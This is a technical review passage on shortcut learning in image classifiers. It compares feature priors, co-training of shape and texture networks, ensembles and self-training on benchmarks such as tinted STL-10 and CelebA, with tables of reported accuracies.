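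In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) counter this bias by training each new network on features that the earlier ones did not use. They show that networks with one hidden layer depend on only a few directions in the input, even on Waterbirds, which leaves most of the input for later networks to use. The combined networks were much more robust to random noise. This is weaker evidence than a test in which the shortcut fails, because noise does not reverse the link between background and label.

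### Outlines and patches

Jain and colleagues decided in advance which features each network could use, a restriction they call a feature prior. They chose shape for one network and texture for the other.

To make a shape network, they converted every image to an edge map and trained an ordinary network on the maps. They tried two methods of edge detection:

- **Canny** smooths the image, converts it to grey and marks each pixel as either edge or not edge.
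- **Sobel** blurs a grey version of the image and records how steeply brightness changes at each point. This softer map keeps some texture.

For texture, they left the images unchanged and used a slimmed-down BagNet, a network in which only a small area of the image, called the receptive field, can influence each internal feature. Here the receptive field was 20 × 20 pixels in a 96 × 96 image, or about 4% of the area. The later layers don't use each patch's position, so a BagNet can respond to fur or grass but not to the arrangement of head, body and legs.

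Each network trained on 100 labelled images per class. The table gives the results on STL-10 without tints. In an ensemble, two trained networks make a joint prediction, and the last column shows how much more accurate this was than the better network alone.

| Pair | Correlation | Separate accuracies | Ensemble | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard + standard | 0.55 | 53.7%, 55.4% | 57.1% | 1.7 |
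| Canny + Canny | 0.52 | 56.3%, 55.0% | 58.2% | 1.9 |
| BagNet + BagNet | 0.49 | 52.0%, 50.3% | 53.4% | 1.4 |
| Standard + BagNet | 0.36 | 53.7%, 52.0% | 57.2% | 3.4 |
| Standard + Canny | 0.31 | 53.7%, 56.3% | 61.0% | 4.7 |
| Canny + BagNet | 0.21 | 56.3%, 52.0% | 61.4% | 5.1 |

The less correlated pairs gained more. The margin of error, about 0.9 points, is too large to tell which of the best two pairs is better, but both clearly beat any pair of networks of the same type.

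A low correlation between two networks is not enough for an accurate ensemble if one network is weak. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs, the Sobel network and BagNet had a correlation of 0.17, but BagNet's accuracy was 42% and their ensemble reached 55.1%. The standard and Sobel networks were more correlated, at 0.26, but their ensemble reached 58.2% because each was about 52% accurate.

### What the restrictions cost

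With so few labels, an edge map loses little that a network could have learned to use, but with more labels the missing information lowers accuracy. On ImageNet images reduced to 96 × 96 pixels, Jain and colleagues' standard network reached 60.3% accuracy, against 51.9% for the Sobel network and 52.6% for BagNet. Combining Sobel with BagNet added 6.8 points to the better of the two, more than twice the gain from combining two standard networks. The two standard networks still made the best ensemble, with 63.4% against 59.4%.

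The loss in accuracy was smaller on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, where the standard network reached 91.7%, BagNet 90.5% and Sobel 86.2%. The best ensemble combined a standard network with a BagNet and reached 93.0%, only slightly better than the 92.8% from two standard networks. Jain and colleagues conclude that better domain-specific priors are needed.

Restricting the features a network can use helps much more when it removes a shortcut. On tinted STL-10, where the tint's colour predicts every training label, the Canny network scored 56.0%, almost the same as its 56.3% without tints. BagNet fell from 52.0% to 13.1%, and the standard network did about as badly.

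This result depends on choosing the right restriction. Edge detection removes a colour tint, but it keeps the outlines of the handwritten digit in an MNIST-CIFAR image and the drain in a chest X-ray, so it would not remove either shortcut. A BagNet may also detect the digit or drain from short stretches of line, in which case both views contain the shortcut and co-training cannot correct it. Someone who chooses edges assumes that the shortcut consists mainly of colour or texture. If the shortcut is unknown, the labelled data cannot confirm this assumption.

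### Changing the activation function

Teney and colleagues made networks favor different features without removing anything from the image. Their algorithm represents an activation function as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trains a network from new random weights each time, with the function held fixed. An outer loop then adjusts the points to improve the trained network's accuracy on validation data.

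The researchers tested this on collages of digits and photographs, similar to the MNIST-CIFAR pairs, and a ReLU network again relied on the digit. They then designed one activation function using validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label, and another using images in which only the digit did. Each function shifted the network towards the intended part of the collage.

In principle, two such functions could supply the two networks for co-training. However, the one that favours photographs came from labelled examples that contradict the shortcut, and there are none when the correlation is complete. The method would avoid this problem if a function designed for one dataset also worked on another. Teney and colleagues found that functions transferred between arithmetic tasks, but did not show this for shortcuts.

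The effect also faded with enough training, and the network again relied mainly on the simpler features, so preserving the effect requires stopping training early. The experiment used small fully connected networks, and Teney and colleagues do not claim to have a method for larger ones.

### Keeping similar networks apart

The training procedure can also make two networks differ, even if they have the same input and architecture and start out similar. Qiao, Shen and colleagues (2018) developed this approach in *Deep Co-Training for Semi-Supervised Image Recognition* because networks trained to agree can become near copies of each other.

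Their training loss has three parts. The first is the usual error on labelled images. The second penalises disagreement on unlabelled images. If *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the networks' predicted class probabilities and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, the penalty is

*H*((*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>)/2) − (*H*(*p*<sub>1</sub>) + *H*(*p*<sub>2</sub>))/2,

which is zero when the two predictions are identical.

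The third part uses adversarial examples, which are images with small changes calculated to make a network fail. The procedure alters an image to fool network 1, then trains network 2 to give the altered image the same prediction that network 1 gave the original. It then does the same with the roles reversed. Each network learns to withstand changes that fool the other, so the two should not fail on the same altered images.

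Qiao and colleagues reported large improvements over earlier methods on four ordinary image datasets. However, their method doesn't prevent both networks from relying on the same shortcut. Adversarial changes are too small to turn a meadow into a beach, so two networks could correctly classify each other's adversarial examples and still both identify cows by the grass.

*Semi-Supervised Learning with Multi-Head Co-Training* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2021) uses random image changes instead. Three output heads share the early layers of one network. For each unlabelled image, a head receives a pseudo-label only if the other two heads agree on a lightly altered (shifted or flipped) copy. The head then trains on its own heavily altered copy, which has random changes to colour and geometry and a square masked out.

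Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels.

| Version | Average error of one head | Error of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.22% | 3.84% |
| All heads receive the same heavily altered copy | 4.45% | 4.03% |
| All heads start with the same weights | 4.28% | 3.86% |
| Self-training with one head | 4.43% | 4.23% |

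Each head did no better than self-training when all heads received the same altered copy. Giving the heads identical starting weights made little difference, which again suggests that random seeds contribute little. The differences are small in absolute terms because all versions already classify about 95% of images correctly.

Sharing layers reduces training time compared with training separate networks. With the smaller of two network sizes, 10,000 training steps took 39 minutes, compared with 30 for a single network and 66 for three separate ones. But the heads must also use the same early features, and the random changes don't consistently steer any head toward a particular feature. One copy may hide the cow and the next may hide the grass, so all three heads can still learn to rely on the grass.

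### Pretrained encoders as views

The results of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suggest that existing models, trained on different data for different purposes, are another source of difference. Rothenberger and Diochnos (2023), in *Meta Co-Training*, use such models as encoders, which turn each image into a list of numbers. They leave the encoders unchanged and train a small network on each encoder's output. This takes little computing power because each encoder has to process each image only once.

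They compared five encoders. CLIP had learned to match images with captions, while the others had learned from images without labels. To check whether each encoder's view was sufficient, they trained a small network on it with 10% of the ImageNet labels and looked for an accuracy of around 75%. This is a looser standard than Blum and Mitchell's, under which each view must determine every label. DINOv2 reached 82.7%, CLIP 80.9% and EsViT 75.8%, but MAE and SwAV reached only 48.5% and 32.6%.

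To check independence, Rothenberger and Diochnos trained a network to predict one encoder's output from another's, then trained a classifier on the predicted outputs. The classifier's accuracy never exceeded 0.16%, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. They acknowledge that this does not prove independence but call it compelling evidence.

Accuracy close to chance when classifying the predicted CLIP outputs is weak evidence that the two views are conditionally independent given the class, as co-training requires, because conditionally independent views would not produce this result. If DINOv2's output revealed that an image shows a cow, but nothing else about CLIP's output, the best prediction would be CLIP's average output for cows, and a classifier could easily recognise the class from that. The low accuracy suggests that the prediction network failed to learn even the class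 information that the two views share.

Meta Co-Training adds feedback to the exchange of pseudo-labels. One network labels an unlabelled image, and the other takes a training step on that label and is then tested on labelled images. The first network becomes more confident in its label if the step improved the other network's performance, and less confident if the step made it worse.

The method reached 85.2% accuracy on ImageNet with 10% of the labels, using CLIP and DINOv2 as views. Plain co-training reached 85.1% with the same pair, even though its accuracy fell over successive rounds, so most of the gain over DINOv2 alone seems to come from combining two good encoders. Combining encoders of unequal quality can lower accuracy. DINOv2 with SwAV reached only 77.3%, well below DINOv2 alone.

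Rothenberger and Diochnos did not test the method on shortcuts, and its feedback could work badly there. If every labelled cow stands on grass, a network can lower its error on the labelled images by using the background. When the first network correctly labels a cow on sand, training on that pseudo-label may weaken the second network's reliance on the background and so raise its error on the labelled images. The feedback would then make the first network less confident in a correct label.

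### Shortcuts that encoders share

Two encoders trained differently can still respond to the same irrelevant details. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., 2026) studied traces that cameras and image processing leave in the pixels, such as those of JPEG compression. These traces are barely visible to people, but they are related to what an image shows. For example, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

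To test whether this relationship makes encoders sensitive to the traces, they assigned a JPEG setting to each ImageNet class and varied how often images of that class had it. As the link between class and setting grew stronger, the networks' internal features contained more information about the JPEG settings, and also about resizing and camera make. The settings also interfered more with object recognition. On the original test images, accuracy fell noticeably only when the link was strong.

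The researchers also trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million captioned web images, with weaker or stronger links between camera settings and topics. Stronger links again made the settings interfere more. Encoders can therefore learn the same kind of shortcut from either labels or captions. DINO models, which are trained without either, are less sensitive to camera settings but not immune, because the traces of those settings also help to match two altered versions of one image.

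For camera traces, the results of Stojnić and colleagues favour pairing CLIP with DINOv2 over pairing two encoders trained on captions. They measured each encoder's sensitivity separately, so their results do not show whether CLIP and DINOv2 would make the same mistakes. The results also do not cover visible shortcuts, such as grass in photos of cows. A good general-purpose encoder probably represents both the cow and the grass, and a small network trained on its output can use either.

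Training with random colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey greatly reduced sensitivity to the traces. For existing encoders, the researchers added one layer trained to hide the JPEG setting while changing the encoder's output as little as possible. The layer also reduced sensitivity to other traces and often improved accuracy on unusual images such as sketches, with the largest gains for the encoders that had been most sensitive. It sometimes made DINOv2 worse, so applying the same correction to both views could weaken the better one.

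## Co-training: networks that label data for each other

On tinted STL-10, the Canny shape network cannot detect the tints, but the BagNet texture network relies on them. Jain and colleagues tested whether the Canny network could correct the BagNet if both also trained on unlabelled images without tints. Their experiments, published in 2022, are still the most direct test of co-training as a remedy for shortcuts. They cover two small datasets, and co-training clearly beat simpler methods on only one.

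### The algorithm

Jain and colleagues extend self-training, in which a single model trains further on its own pseudo-labels, to two networks:

1. Train a shape network and a texture network separately on the labelled images.
2. Have both networks classify every unlabelled image.
3. For each class, take the images that each network most confidently assigns to it, and pool the two networks' choices.
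4. Train both networks again on the labelled images and the pool.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 20 rounds, raising the number of images each network supplies by 5% of the unlabelled data per round.
6. Train a standard network, which receives the full colour image, on the labelled images and the final pool.

Suppose there are 10,000 unlabelled images and ten classes. In round 1, each network supplies 500 images (5%), the 50 it is most confident about in each class. The two networks may choose some of the same images, so the pool has between 50 and 100 images per class. In round 2, the retrained networks classify all the images again and each supplies 100 per class. By round 20, each supplies 1,000 per class, which covers the whole collection if the classes are equally common.

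In the example in Jain and colleagues' slides, the shape network is 99% confident that one image shows a bird and 95% confident that another shows a deer. The texture network is 98% confident that a third shows a dog and 90% confident that a fourth shows a car. These four images enter the pool, while those with confidence of 82% or less stay out.

Choosing images class by class prevents the easiest classes from filling the pool. But each network supplies a fixed number of labels, even if they are poor. Some other versions of co-training set a minimum confidence. *Diverse Cotraining Makes Strong Semi-Supervised Segmentor* (2023) does so when it co-trains a convolutional network and a transformer to mark which pixels belong to which object. Pan and Woodard (2025), in *Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training under Data Scarcity and Distribution Shift*, combine a minimum confidence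 with a cap on the number of labels, and they train each model only on labels from the other. In the algorithm of Jain and colleagues, each network also trains on its own pseudo-labels, so a network that relies on a shortcut keeps training on some labels based on that shortcut.

The last step produces one network that can use both shape and texture. It also allows a comparison with simpler methods, because the same kind of standard network can instead train on pseudo-labels from just one of the two networks.

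### Results with colour tints

Every network in the table started from the tinted labelled images, and the test images had no tints.

| Network | Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | labelled images only | 14.0% |
| BagNet | labelled images only | 13.1% |
| Canny | labelled images only | 56.0% |
| BagNet | self-training | 13.5% |
| BagNet | co-training with Canny | 55.3% |
| Standard | pseudo-labels from the shape model alone | 57.8% |
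| Standard | pseudo-labels from co-training | 57.9% |

Self-training left the BagNet close to the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. The network labelled untinted images by whatever colours they contained, and training on those labels reinforced the same rule. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that two other pseudo-labelling methods, STAR and ATDOC, did poorly on three benchmarks with spurious correlations, and gives a similar explanation, that shortcuts produce wrong pseudo-labels and further training spreads the errors.

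Co-training brought the BagNet's accuracy to 55.3%, about 42 points higher than self-training did. This was slightly better than the 52.0% reached by a BagNet trained on the same number of untinted labelled images and no unlabelled data. Unlabelled images and a suitable partner therefore made up for the accuracy this network had lost because of the tints.

The benefit disappears in the final network, which reached 57.9% accuracy with co-training and 57.8% when trained on pseudo-labels from the shape-based Canny network alone. The BagNet may have added so little because it learned mostly from the Canny network's labels and came to make similar mistakes.

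Testing on untinted images also does not show how the corrected networks would classify an image with a misleading tint. A network could learn to use the tint when there is one and the object's texture when there is not. It would fit all its training data and do well on the test, but it would still misclassify a picture of a ship with the tint of the class "horse".

### Why the correction runs the right way

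Co-training sends labels in both directions, so the BagNet's labels could have made the Canny network worse instead. The slides describe the effect as mutual: "Models can steer each other away from misleading features". With tints, however, the Canny network seems to have corrected the BagNet more than the reverse, most likely because only the BagNet's input contains colour. The experiments do not test each step of this explanation.

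The Canny network trains on labels from the BagNet, which might label a bluish photograph of a dog as an airplane because the labelled airplanes had a blue tint. An edge map contains no blue, so the Canny network cannot learn to associate blue with airplanes. To fit the label, it would have to find something in the dog's outline that suggests an airplane. If the BagNet's mistakes have little to do with outlines, they act as random noise and tend to average out over many images.

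This can work even when most of the pooled labels are wrong. Suppose 80% of the Canny network's labels are right in round 1, but only 13% of the BagNet's. If each supplies 500 labels, 46.5% of the total are right. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, images of any one class get each wrong label only about 6% of the time, so the true class is still by far their most common label.

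In practice, the mistakes will not be spread so evenly. Colour and outline are related even in untinted photographs, because airplanes often appear against blue sky and ships on blue water. A BagNet that associates blue with one class will therefore give many airplanes and ships the same wrong label. Edge detection keeps the Canny network from learning the colour rule itself, but the network could still learn some of these mistakes from the outlines of the airplanes and ships.

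In the other direction, the Canny network labels the dog as a dog, and the BagNet has to fit that label to an untinted image. Patches of fur predict the Canny network's labels much better than colour does, so the BagNet learns to use texture. As it does, its own pseudo-labels contain fewer colour-based mistakes in later rounds.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) uses similar reasoning for a method that transfers labels in only one direction. One classifier uses features that stay reliable across datasets. It labels new data, and a second classifier learns from these labels how to use less reliable features in the new setting. Like Blum and Mitchell's theorem, the method relies on conditional independence between the two sets of features. Only the second classifier is trained on these labels, and only once, so the less reliable features cannot affect the first.

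Pan and Woodard state a similar result for co-training. Let *e*<sub>1</sub> be the error rate of the weaker model and *e*<sub>2</sub> that of the stronger model, which must be below one half. If the views are conditionally independent and the weaker model trains on enough reliable pseudo-labels from the stronger one, its expected new error is at most

(1 − α)*e*<sub>1</sub> + α*e*<sub>2</sub>,

where α is a number above 0 and at most 1. The BagNet started with an error rate of 86.9% and the Canny network with 44.0%. Co-training brought the BagNet's error down to 44.7%, which corresponds to an α of about 0.98. The weaker model thus became almost as accurate as the stronger one had been at the start, which is the most this result can guarantee.

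Pan and Woodard also state that repeated rounds shrink the larger of the two errors by a constant factor, down to a minimum. That does not follow from averaging alone, because if both models have an error rate of 30%, any weighted average of the two rates is also 30%. Like the earlier theorems, theirs assumes that labelled and unlabelled data come from the same distribution, so it does not strictly cover the tint experiment.

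Experiments on knowledge distillation provide separate evidence that one network can pass its preference for shape to another. In distillation, a student network learns to match the probabilities that a teacher network assigns to each class. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) measured shape bias, the share of decisions that follow shape when an image's shape and texture suggest different classes. The teacher, a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures, had a shape bias of about 0.81, while the student, a smaller ResNet-18, had one of about 0.21 when trained without the teacher. Distillation on ordinary photographs raised the student's shape bias, and giving more weight to matching the teacher raised it further.

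The effect was much weaker when the teacher was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The transformer had a shape bias of 0.615 but barely changed the ResNet-18's, and the paper suggests that the two architectures differed too much. This may matter for co-training, because a partner with a very different architecture makes mistakes that differ more from the network's own but may also be harder to learn from.

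*The Shape of Events* (2026) used a teacher trained on data from event cameras, which record changes in brightness and so mainly capture edges. Its student, which received ordinary colour images, became strongly biased towards shape. Both distillation studies support the idea that a shape network can change which features its partner uses. Because the teaching went only one way, they do not show what happens to the shape network when its partner also labels data for it.

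### Results with hair colour

The CelebA experiment is closer to a real problem because its shortcut, hair colour, occurs naturally in the portraits. The networks predict gender, and the labelled portraits show only blond women and non-blond men. In round 1, each network supplies 100 portraits per gender, or 5% of the 4,000 unlabelled portraits in total.

The BagNet reached 64.9% accuracy with self-training and 91.4% when co-trained with the Canny network. A standard network reached 92.0% when trained on pseudo-labels from co-training, compared with 86.6% when trained on pseudo-labels from the Canny network alone. Adding the BagNet therefore cut the final error rate by about two-fifths, whereas it had made no real contribution with the tints.

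These averages cover groups of very different sizes. A classifier that used only hair colour would be right on 50.2% of the test portraits, so the other 49.8% contradict the shortcut. Almost all of the contradicting portraits show non-blond women, and only about 1% of the test portraits show blond men. Portraits that fit the shortcut can contribute at most 50.2 points to a network's accuracy, so any accuracy above 50.2% must come from portraits that contradict it.

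| Network | Overall accuracy | Minimum accuracy on the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, self-training | 64.9% | 30% |
| BagNet, co-training | 91.4% | 83% |
| Standard, taught by the shape model alone | 86.6% | 73% |
| Standard, taught through co-training | 92.0% | 84% |

The true figures are higher if a network also made mistakes on portraits that fit the shortcut. For example, if the self-trained BagNet was right on 90% of those, it was right on about 40% of the exceptions, which is still less than half.

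Jain and colleagues also report accuracy for each group. Co-training clearly improved accuracy on non-blond women, but the experiment doesn't show that it helps blond men more than self-training with the shape-based Canny network, because the difference was within the margin of error. Overall accuracy can't settle the question either, because the test set has so few blond men that a network that misclassified all of them would lose only about one percentage point.

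The BagNet probably contributed more on CelebA because it had already learned more useful features there. On tinted STL-10 it had learned almost nothing except the tints. On CelebA it reached 64.9% after self-training, well above the 50.2% available from hair colour alone, so it must also have used other features. Small patches can show stubble or make-up, which an edge map captures poorly. Each network could therefore learn from the other, as the theory of co-training assumes.

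The unlabelled data also helped, because half of the portraits in it contradict the hair-colour rule. Most real collections contain far fewer such exceptions, and someone would have to find them first. Jain and colleagues also tested less favourable mixtures, which a later section covers.

### Joint training without unlabelled data

No one appears to have repeated these two experiments directly, or to have tested the same algorithm on a larger dataset with a known shortcut. The closest study is *InBiaseD*, by Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2022), who rebuilt both datasets but used a different method. They trained two ResNet-18 networks at the same time, one on colour images and one on Sobel edge maps, using only labelled images. Each network's loss penalizes differences from the other network in class probabilities and internal features, and the networks do not exchange pseudo-labels. The table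 shows average accuracies over three training runs.

| Network or pair | Tinted STL-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Colour network, trained alone | 14.7% | 66.1% |
| Shape network, trained alone | 77.8% | 55.9% |
| Colour network, trained with a shape network | 57.3% | 71.8% |
| Shape network, trained with a colour network | 65.9% | 54.2% |
| Ensemble of two colour networks | 14.5% | 66.1% |
| Ensemble of the jointly trained colour and shape networks | 77.1% | 74.2% |

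On tinted STL-10, the shape network greatly improved the colour network even though every training image had a tint. The penalties probably explain this. Two airplanes with the same tint have different outlines, so the shape network produces different internal features for them, and the colour network cannot match those features using the tint alone.

The colour network still scored about 20 points below a shape network trained alone. Joint training also lowered the shape network's accuracy, from 77.8% to 65.9%. The shape network cannot have learned the colour rule, because its edge maps contain no tint, but training it to match a partner that used colour seems to have made its features less useful. A network that cannot detect a shortcut can therefore still be harmed by a partner that relies on it.

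In a further test by Gowda and colleagues, on handwritten digits with class-specific colours, a stronger shortcut limited the transfer. The colour network, trained with a shape network, reached 57.3% when the colour was on the digit, 33.8% when it was on the background and 20.5% when both had class-specific colours. A shape network trained alone scored between 65% and 67% in all three cases. The shape information was therefore about equally available each time, but the colour network used less of it when colour was a stronger cue. Unlabelled images that break the link between colour and class, as in the experiments of Jain and colleagues, might prevent this.

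On CelebA, joint training raised accuracy on non-blond women from 35.8% to 45.9% and on blond men from 64.3% to 70.2%. The colour network still misclassified more than half of the non-blond women. Jain and colleagues' final accuracy of 92.0% is far above the 71.8% here, as one would expect if unlabelled exceptions matter. But the two studies also used different networks and edge maps, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the unlabelled data.

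The shape network was also much weaker in this study. Trained alone, it classified only 41% of non-blond men correctly, even though its training set included them. Relying on hair colour would have helped it classify this group, so its poor result must have another cause. The CelebA result of Gowda and colleagues is therefore a weak test of what a good shape network can pass on.

### Co-training or an ensemble

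An ensemble is a simpler way to use two different networks, but it works poorly if one of them relies on a shortcut, because averaging their predictions does not change what either has learned. After self-training on tinted STL-10, the BagNet classifies only 13.5% of test images correctly. Even choosing the right network for every image would therefore add at most 13.5 percentage points to the Canny network's accuracy. A plain average does not make that choice, and it can turn the Canny network's correct answers into wrong ones when the BagNet is confident in a wrong answer.

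Gowda and colleagues found that an ensemble of two colour networks was no more accurate than a single colour network on either shortcut dataset. An ensemble of a colour network and a shape network was much more accurate on tinted STL-10, but at 77.1% it only matched a shape network trained alone. On CelebA, the same kind of mixed ensemble reached 74.2%, higher than either member, so averaging can still help after joint training if both networks contribute useful information.

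Jain and colleagues' co-training algorithm also produces a single standard network, whereas an ensemble has to run both networks on every new image. However, the algorithm needs unlabelled images, and training takes much longer because both networks train again in each of 20 rounds.

Neither approach fully replaces labelled data that lacks the shortcut. The ensemble of a Canny network and a BagNet trained on untinted labelled images reached 61.4% accuracy without using any unlabelled data, compared with 57.9% for the final co-trained network.

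### Ordinary images and the number of labels

Jain and colleagues also tried co-training on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 without planted shortcuts. With few labels, it improved accuracy, and part of the gain came from using networks with different feature priors. With 4,000 labels, or 400 per class, this advantage disappeared.

On ordinary images, co-training a shape network with a texture network is useful mainly when labels are very scarce. With more labels, a standard network can learn when to use shape and when to use texture, so the two restricted networks add less.

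This changes when a shortcut predicts every label, because adding tinted images to the labelled set does not weaken the shortcut. A partner that cannot detect the tint should therefore stay useful for longer as the labelled set grows. The results at 4,000 labels come from ordinary images, so they do not test this prediction.

Gowda and colleagues' results on ordinary datasets also suggest that training with a shape network helps less when labels are plentiful. They trained a colour network jointly with either a shape network or a second colour network, which separates the benefit of shape from the benefit of having any partner.

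| Dataset | Colour network alone | With a second colour network | With a shape network |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 81.0% | 82.5% | 84.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 62.2% | 64.1% | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.4% | 79.4% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% |

On the first three datasets, about half of the gain came from having any partner and the rest from the partner's use of shape. CIFAR-10 showed almost no gain. It has 5,000 labelled training images per class, compared with 500 in each of the others, and the colour network already classified over 95% of its test images correctly.

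Gowda and colleagues found that a shape-focused partner network still helped with 500 labels per class, whereas the advantage that Jain and colleagues found had disappeared at 400. The two results are compatible because Gowda and colleagues used no unlabelled data. Self-training on unlabelled images can provide some of the same improvement, leaving less for a second network to add.

### Larger and more realistic tests

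Researchers have tested co-training on larger datasets, but without a known shortcut. In Rothenberger and Diochnos's ImageNet experiment, accuracy fell over successive rounds, which suggests that running a fixed 20 rounds may not always be wise. *Diverse Cotraining Makes Strong Semi-Supervised Segmentor* extends the approach from labeling whole images to labeling pixels and argues that different architectures can partly replace independent views. Its tests also use data without a known shortcut. These studies show that co-training works with larger datasets and newer architectures, but higher average accuracy does not show whether a network has stopped using a shortcut.

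*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation via Cross-architecture Consistency Regularization* (Zhang and Hsu, 2025) deals with a shortcut that arose naturally. Zhang and Hsu wanted to locate industrial smoke in photographs using only labels for whole images. Smoke usually appears with a chimney, so a classifier can report smoke correctly while responding to the chimney. In maps of the image areas that most influenced each classifier, a ResNet separated smoke from its surroundings better but blurred the boundaries, while a vision transformer drew sharper boundaries but more often included irrelevant objects.

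Zhang and Hsu trained the two networks to produce similar internal features and reported better results than earlier methods on their own dataset. Like Gowda and colleagues, they did not have the networks exchange pseudo-labels. They relied on a difference they observed between the two architectures, rather than choosing a feature prior that would exclude chimneys. A ResNet can detect a chimney as well as smoke, so nothing in its input guarantees that it will still be misled less than the other network on other images.

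## When one teacher is enough

Co-training uses two networks, but the second does not always help. On tinted STL-10, a standard network learned as much from the shape network's labels alone as from those of the co-trained pair, but on CelebA it learned more from the pair. Self-training and one-way labelling, in which a fixed teacher labels data for a student, are simpler methods that use a single teacher. Either can weaken or strengthen a shortcut, depending largely on how the teacher behaves on images that contradict the shortcut.

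### A network that corrects itself

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) proved in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* that self-training can remove a spurious feature under certain conditions, even though it provides no information about which features are spurious.

In their model, each input *x* has a signal part *x*<sub>1</sub> and a spurious part *x*<sub>2</sub>. A linear classifier computes *w*<sub>1</sub>·*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>·*x*<sub>2</sub> and uses the sign of the total to choose between two labels. The further the total is from zero, the more confident the classifier is. The spurious part predicts the label in the labelled data, but in the unlabelled data it is Gaussian noise, independent of both the signal and the label. The two classes are equally common in the unlabelled data. With cows and camels, either animal would be equally likely to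 stand on grass or sand.

Training minimises the average of exp(−|*w*·*x*|) over the unlabelled data, which favours confident answers whatever the label. After each step, the procedure rescales the weights to a length of one, so the classifier cannot gain confidence just by enlarging them. Chen and colleagues show that this procedure is equivalent to pseudo-labelling with fresh labels after every step.

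The main theorem sets conditions on the starting classifier and on the data:

- The signal weights must have a length of at least one half.
- The spurious part of the output must vary little from one example to the next.
- The average loss on the unlabelled data must already be low.
- The signal must form well-separated clusters, each with a single peak and neither too wide nor too narrow.

The length of the spurious weights then falls below any chosen ε after a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). The number of unlabelled examples needed grows as 1/ε<sup>4</sup>, so halving ε requires 16 times as many. This theorem does not bound the final accuracy. A second theorem, for a one-dimensional signal with one Gaussian cluster per class, guarantees that if the starting error is low enough, training converges to the most accurate linear classifier.

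Unlike co-training, self-training does not require anyone to choose views, but the classifier has to start out fairly accurate on the unlabelled data.

### Why confidence can weaken a shortcut

A simplified case with only two colours shows the mechanism. Suppose the signal in an image contributes μ to the output, with μ positive, and the colour either adds or subtracts *s*. If both colours are equally likely, the average loss is

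e<sup>−μ</sup> cosh *s* when *s* < μ,  and  e<sup>−*s*</sup> cosh μ when *s* > μ.

When *s* is below μ, the colour never changes the answer and the loss rises with *s*, so training reduces the weight on colour. When *s* is above μ, the colour decides the answer and the loss falls as *s* grows, so training increases that weight. Chen and colleagues' Gaussian version has a similar threshold.

Training averages these effects over all images. At *s* = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to *s* is 0.16 for an image with μ = 2, −0.37 for one with μ = 0, and only 0.00005 for one with μ = 10. A few ambiguous images can therefore outweigh thousands with very confident predictions and strengthen the shortcut, even if nearly all the pseudo-labels are right. The condition on the clusters' shape rules this out by ensuring that enough images have intermediate confidence.

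### Gains and a failure

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on neural networks, using portraits from CelebA and coloured handwritten digits. In the unlabelled and test data, the shortcut was unrelated to the label.

| Task and shortcut | Link in the labelled data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, with hair colour | complete | 81% | 88% |
| Ten digits, with colour | 0.95 | 82% | 91% |
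| Low or high digit, with colour | partial | 94% | 96% |
| Ten digits, with colour | 0.97 | 72% | 67% |

Self-training raised accuracy by nine points when the correlation between colour and digit was 0.95, but lowered it by five when the correlation was 0.97. The starting network mattered more than whether the correlation was complete. Hair colour predicted every label in the labelled portraits, yet the starting network reached 81% where hair colour was uninformative, so it must have learned other features too. On tinted STL-10, self-training failed to correct a BagNet that had not learned other features.

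Chen and colleagues also checked the mechanism on the task with two groups of digits by measuring how a network's output for each test digit varied with colour. For 93% of the digits, the average output moved away from zero without changing sign and the variation between colours shrank, as the theory predicts. Self-training corrected the network's predictions for 349 of the 10,000 test digits and introduced 86 new mistakes.

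### Confident mistakes

A network with high average accuracy may still be a poor starting point for further training. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) examines networks that keep training on unlabelled test images as they arrive. It compares a new method, DeYO ("Destroy Your Object"), with Tent, a standard method that makes the network more confident in its current answers.

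| Network | Coloured digits, average | Coloured digits, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 63.4% | 20.1% | 83.2% | 64.9% |
| After Tent | 57.1% | 9.8% | 83.0% | 54.1% |
| After DeYO | 78.2% | 67.4% | 87.4% | 73.9% |

The network started with a higher average accuracy on Waterbirds than Chen and colleagues' network had on CelebA. Tent still lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 11 points and hardly changed the average. Four other adaptation methods also lowered worst-group accuracy on both datasets.

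The warning sign was visible before adaptation, when the most confident quarter of predictions in the worst group was the least accurate. The two-colour example helps explain why this matters. On an image that contradicts the shortcut, the output is μ − *s*, so the network is wrong when *s* exceeds μ, and its confidence in the mistake grows with the difference. Confident mistakes therefore mean that *s* is far above μ, which is when further training strengthens the shortcut.

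DeYO cuts each image into patches and shuffles them, which destroys the object's shape but keeps local colour and texture. If the network's confidence in its pseudo-label barely drops, the prediction did not depend much on shape, and DeYO leaves that image out of training. This gives a single network some of the protection that a separate shape network gives in co-training. Like co-training, it assumes that the shortcut does not depend on shape. Shuffling also destroys a handwritten digit, so DeYO could accept predictions based on the digit in an MNIST-CIFAR image.

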